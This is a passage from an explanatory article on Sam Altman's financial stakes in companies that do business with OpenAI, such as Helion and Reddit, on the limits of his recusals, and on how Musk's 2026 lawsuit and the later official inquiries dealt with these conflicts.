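Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies. The table includes the five for which The Star and GeekWire reported values.

| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.65 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Payment services |
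| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Joint research |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | None; over $600 million when it went public in 2024 | $200 million data deal in 2024 |

A large deal can involve only a small conflict. The Cerebras contract is the biggest in the table, but Altman's stake in the company was worth about 0.1% of his fortune. Helion matters far more, because he owns roughly a third of it and it makes up most of the total. The Helion figure is also the least certain, because the company has no revenue and its value depends on what private investors last agreed to pay.

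Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and became its chairman that year. In 2021 he invested another $375 million. The Star reports that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024 that allowed OpenAI to buy Helion's electricity in the future. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI has never received power from Helion, which has yet to finish its first commercial plant.

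In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that he later proposed a larger deal, in which OpenAI would invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The investment would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 while OpenAI and Helion explored a bigger partnership. The companies signed a second agreement that month, and Altman testified that he didn't know its details.

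At a $35 billion valuation, Altman's stake in Helion would have risen on paper from $1.65 billion to about $10.5 billion, coincidentally the same amount the reported 7% of OpenAI would have been worth in 2024. If OpenAI's $500 million investment had then failed completely, Altman would have borne almost none of OpenAI's loss because he had no shares in the company.

Ten state attorneys general have made this point more generally, arguing that without direct equity Altman's interests are only partly aligned with OpenAI's performance, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. They are right, but shares would hardly have helped here. If Altman had owned 7% of OpenAI, his portion of a $500 million loss would have been $35 million, against a paper gain of nearly $9 billion.

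None of this makes Helion a bad partner. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant starting in 2028. Altman could not easily have cashed out a paper gain of that size. But OpenAI needed someone other than Altman to judge whether $35 billion was a fair price.

### What recusal covered

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest. GeekWire reported that when Molo asked Altman what his recusal from Helion matters had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

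That was narrow enough to leave Altman free to suggest Helion to the board and recommend it, as he did in 2022. He also acknowledged that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, work he had been doing while he chaired an energy company.

The employees who assess such a deal still work for Altman, who proposed it. According to the *Journal* report that the House Oversight Committee cited, the Helion investment proposal unnerved some OpenAI staff, who avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried their messages might end up in court. Recusal also depends on who takes over. The committee noted that Brockman holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman is no longer a director, so these ties matter less for the board's final vote than for the work before it.

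Altman's recusal was even looser in the Reddit deal, which he helped negotiate while he held Reddit shares. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to participate because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

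Most people would not say that someone who negotiated a deal had recused himself from it, whatever the board agreed to. Every 10% rise in Reddit's share price was worth about $60 million to Altman. When OpenAI announced the partnership in May 2024, it disclosed that he was a Reddit shareholder, and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. This may all be true, but a reader would have concluded that Altman had not been involved.

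OpenAI's formal safeguards have improved since 2023. The *Journal* reported that the old board knew little about Altman's investments and could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. After he returned, the new board assigned an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, and OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its policy on such conflicts. But OpenAI publishes neither the policy nor the annual disclosures that directors and officers make under it, so outsiders have to rely on assurances from OpenAI and Altman that the system works.

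### The prospect of a future grant

Someone who expects to receive shares has a reason to care about their value before owning any. In September 2024, the restructuring plan under discussion reportedly included equity for Altman. If he expected that grant, he had a personal interest in whether the board adopted the plan.

This is the weakest of the three cases, though. Altman had no right to any shares, and the restructuring gave him none. He now says he regrets not taking stock, so a future grant is possible, but almost every executive hopes to be paid later. That hope would become a serious conflict if Altman helped choose the terms or timing of his own grant.

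### What Musk alleged and what Altman said under oath

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. He alleged that they had secured his donations for a nonprofit, turned it into a for-profit business and enriched themselves. He also accused Altman of self-dealing, or using a position of trust for his own benefit. OpenAI's (2025) motion for summary judgment, a request to decide claims without a trial, listed 21 companies as defendants, 11 of which belonged to the Startup Fund or its offshoots.

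The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and Altman testified on 12 May. Molo first asked whether he was "completely trustworthy", and Altman said he believed so. Molo then cited former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, and Altman said he disagreed with them. He conceded that he had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

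Molo also used the Senate answer as an example of untruthfulness. He said Altman had told the senators he had no equity without mentioning his indirect interest. Altman confirmed the interest but denied being dishonest in general, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also said he had fully disclosed his conflicts over outside investments and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported.

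Molo also asked whether Altman, who sits on the board that appoints the chief executive, would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman said. The question was partly for show, since he is only one member of that board. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury during the cross-examination that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", and OpenAI's lawyers later complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Their complaint is fair about some of the questioning, but it doesn't apply to the list of holdings or to what Altman himself said about his recusals.

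Altman's lack of shares was an obvious reply to the charge that he had converted a charity to enrich himself. That reply works much better for him than for Brockman, who testified that his own stake was worth more than $20 billion. Yet the defense seems to have relied on it less than one might expect. In its motion, OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing to sue over the alleged charitable trust, that nobody had made an actionable misrepresentation to him, and that he had brought several claims too late. It did not list Altman's lack of shares among its grounds.

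On the stand, Altman put more emphasis on what the nonprofit had gained. He said he had done his best "to maximize the value of the nonprofit" and doubted that he could have got much more than $200 billion into it another way. That is a good answer to the claim that he looted the charity, but it has little bearing on Helion, because a chief executive can make a nonprofit very rich and still steer some of its business toward his own companies.

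In closing arguments, Molo told the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman.

### Why the verdict leaves these questions open

The jury did not have to choose, because it found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors reached this verdict on 18 May after about two hours of deliberation. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict and dismissed the case.

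Deadlines of this kind depend mainly on when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, that he had grounds to sue. In its motion, OpenAI had argued for a three-year limit on the fraud claims and a limit of two or three years on unjust enrichment. Musk testified that in late 2022 he came to think "these guys are betraying their promise", PBS reported. That would have put his August 2024 lawsuit within either limit, but the jury evidently thought he had reason to act sooner.

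The verdict form shows that the jurors decided only whether Musk's claims were too late and never ruled on the allegations, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI therefore can't cite the verdict as a finding that Altman was honest or free of conflicts, nor can Musk treat it as evidence that he nearly won. Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", which is roughly right. He then said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but no court has found that.

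Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled much about Altman's candor. The main claims were about what OpenAI's leaders owed Musk and the charity, so the jurors could have decided them without ruling on Altman's Senate answer or on whether Helion's terms were fair.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a ruling.

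### Requests and investigations

Three official actions from May and June 2026 are easy to run together, and only two of them concern Altman's investments.

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May. It said it was investigating whether companies use nonprofit money to inflate the value of startups in which their executives hold stakes, and it cited Helion. It asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee, and for the company's conflict-of-interest policies and related documents going back to 2015, by 22 May. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and there seems to be no public record of a later step.

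Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the SEC, asking it to examine OpenAI's IPO filings closely. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to Columbia Gorge News. One reason for their request was that state pension funds that track the market would be "forced buyers" of the shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined to comment, and there is no public sign that it has opened an inquiry into Altman's investments.

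In June a coalition of states began a formal investigation of OpenAI and served it with a subpoena. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of subjects, which are mostly about users and include advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. The list does not include Altman's investments.

An IPO might reveal more than any of these. SEC rules require a company going public to describe recent transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, even an indirect one. Owning less than 10% of the other company generally doesn't count as such an interest. Altman owns a third of Helion, so OpenAI would probably have to describe its recent Helion deals. His $633 million Stripe stake is far below 10% of that company, so OpenAI might not have to mention it.
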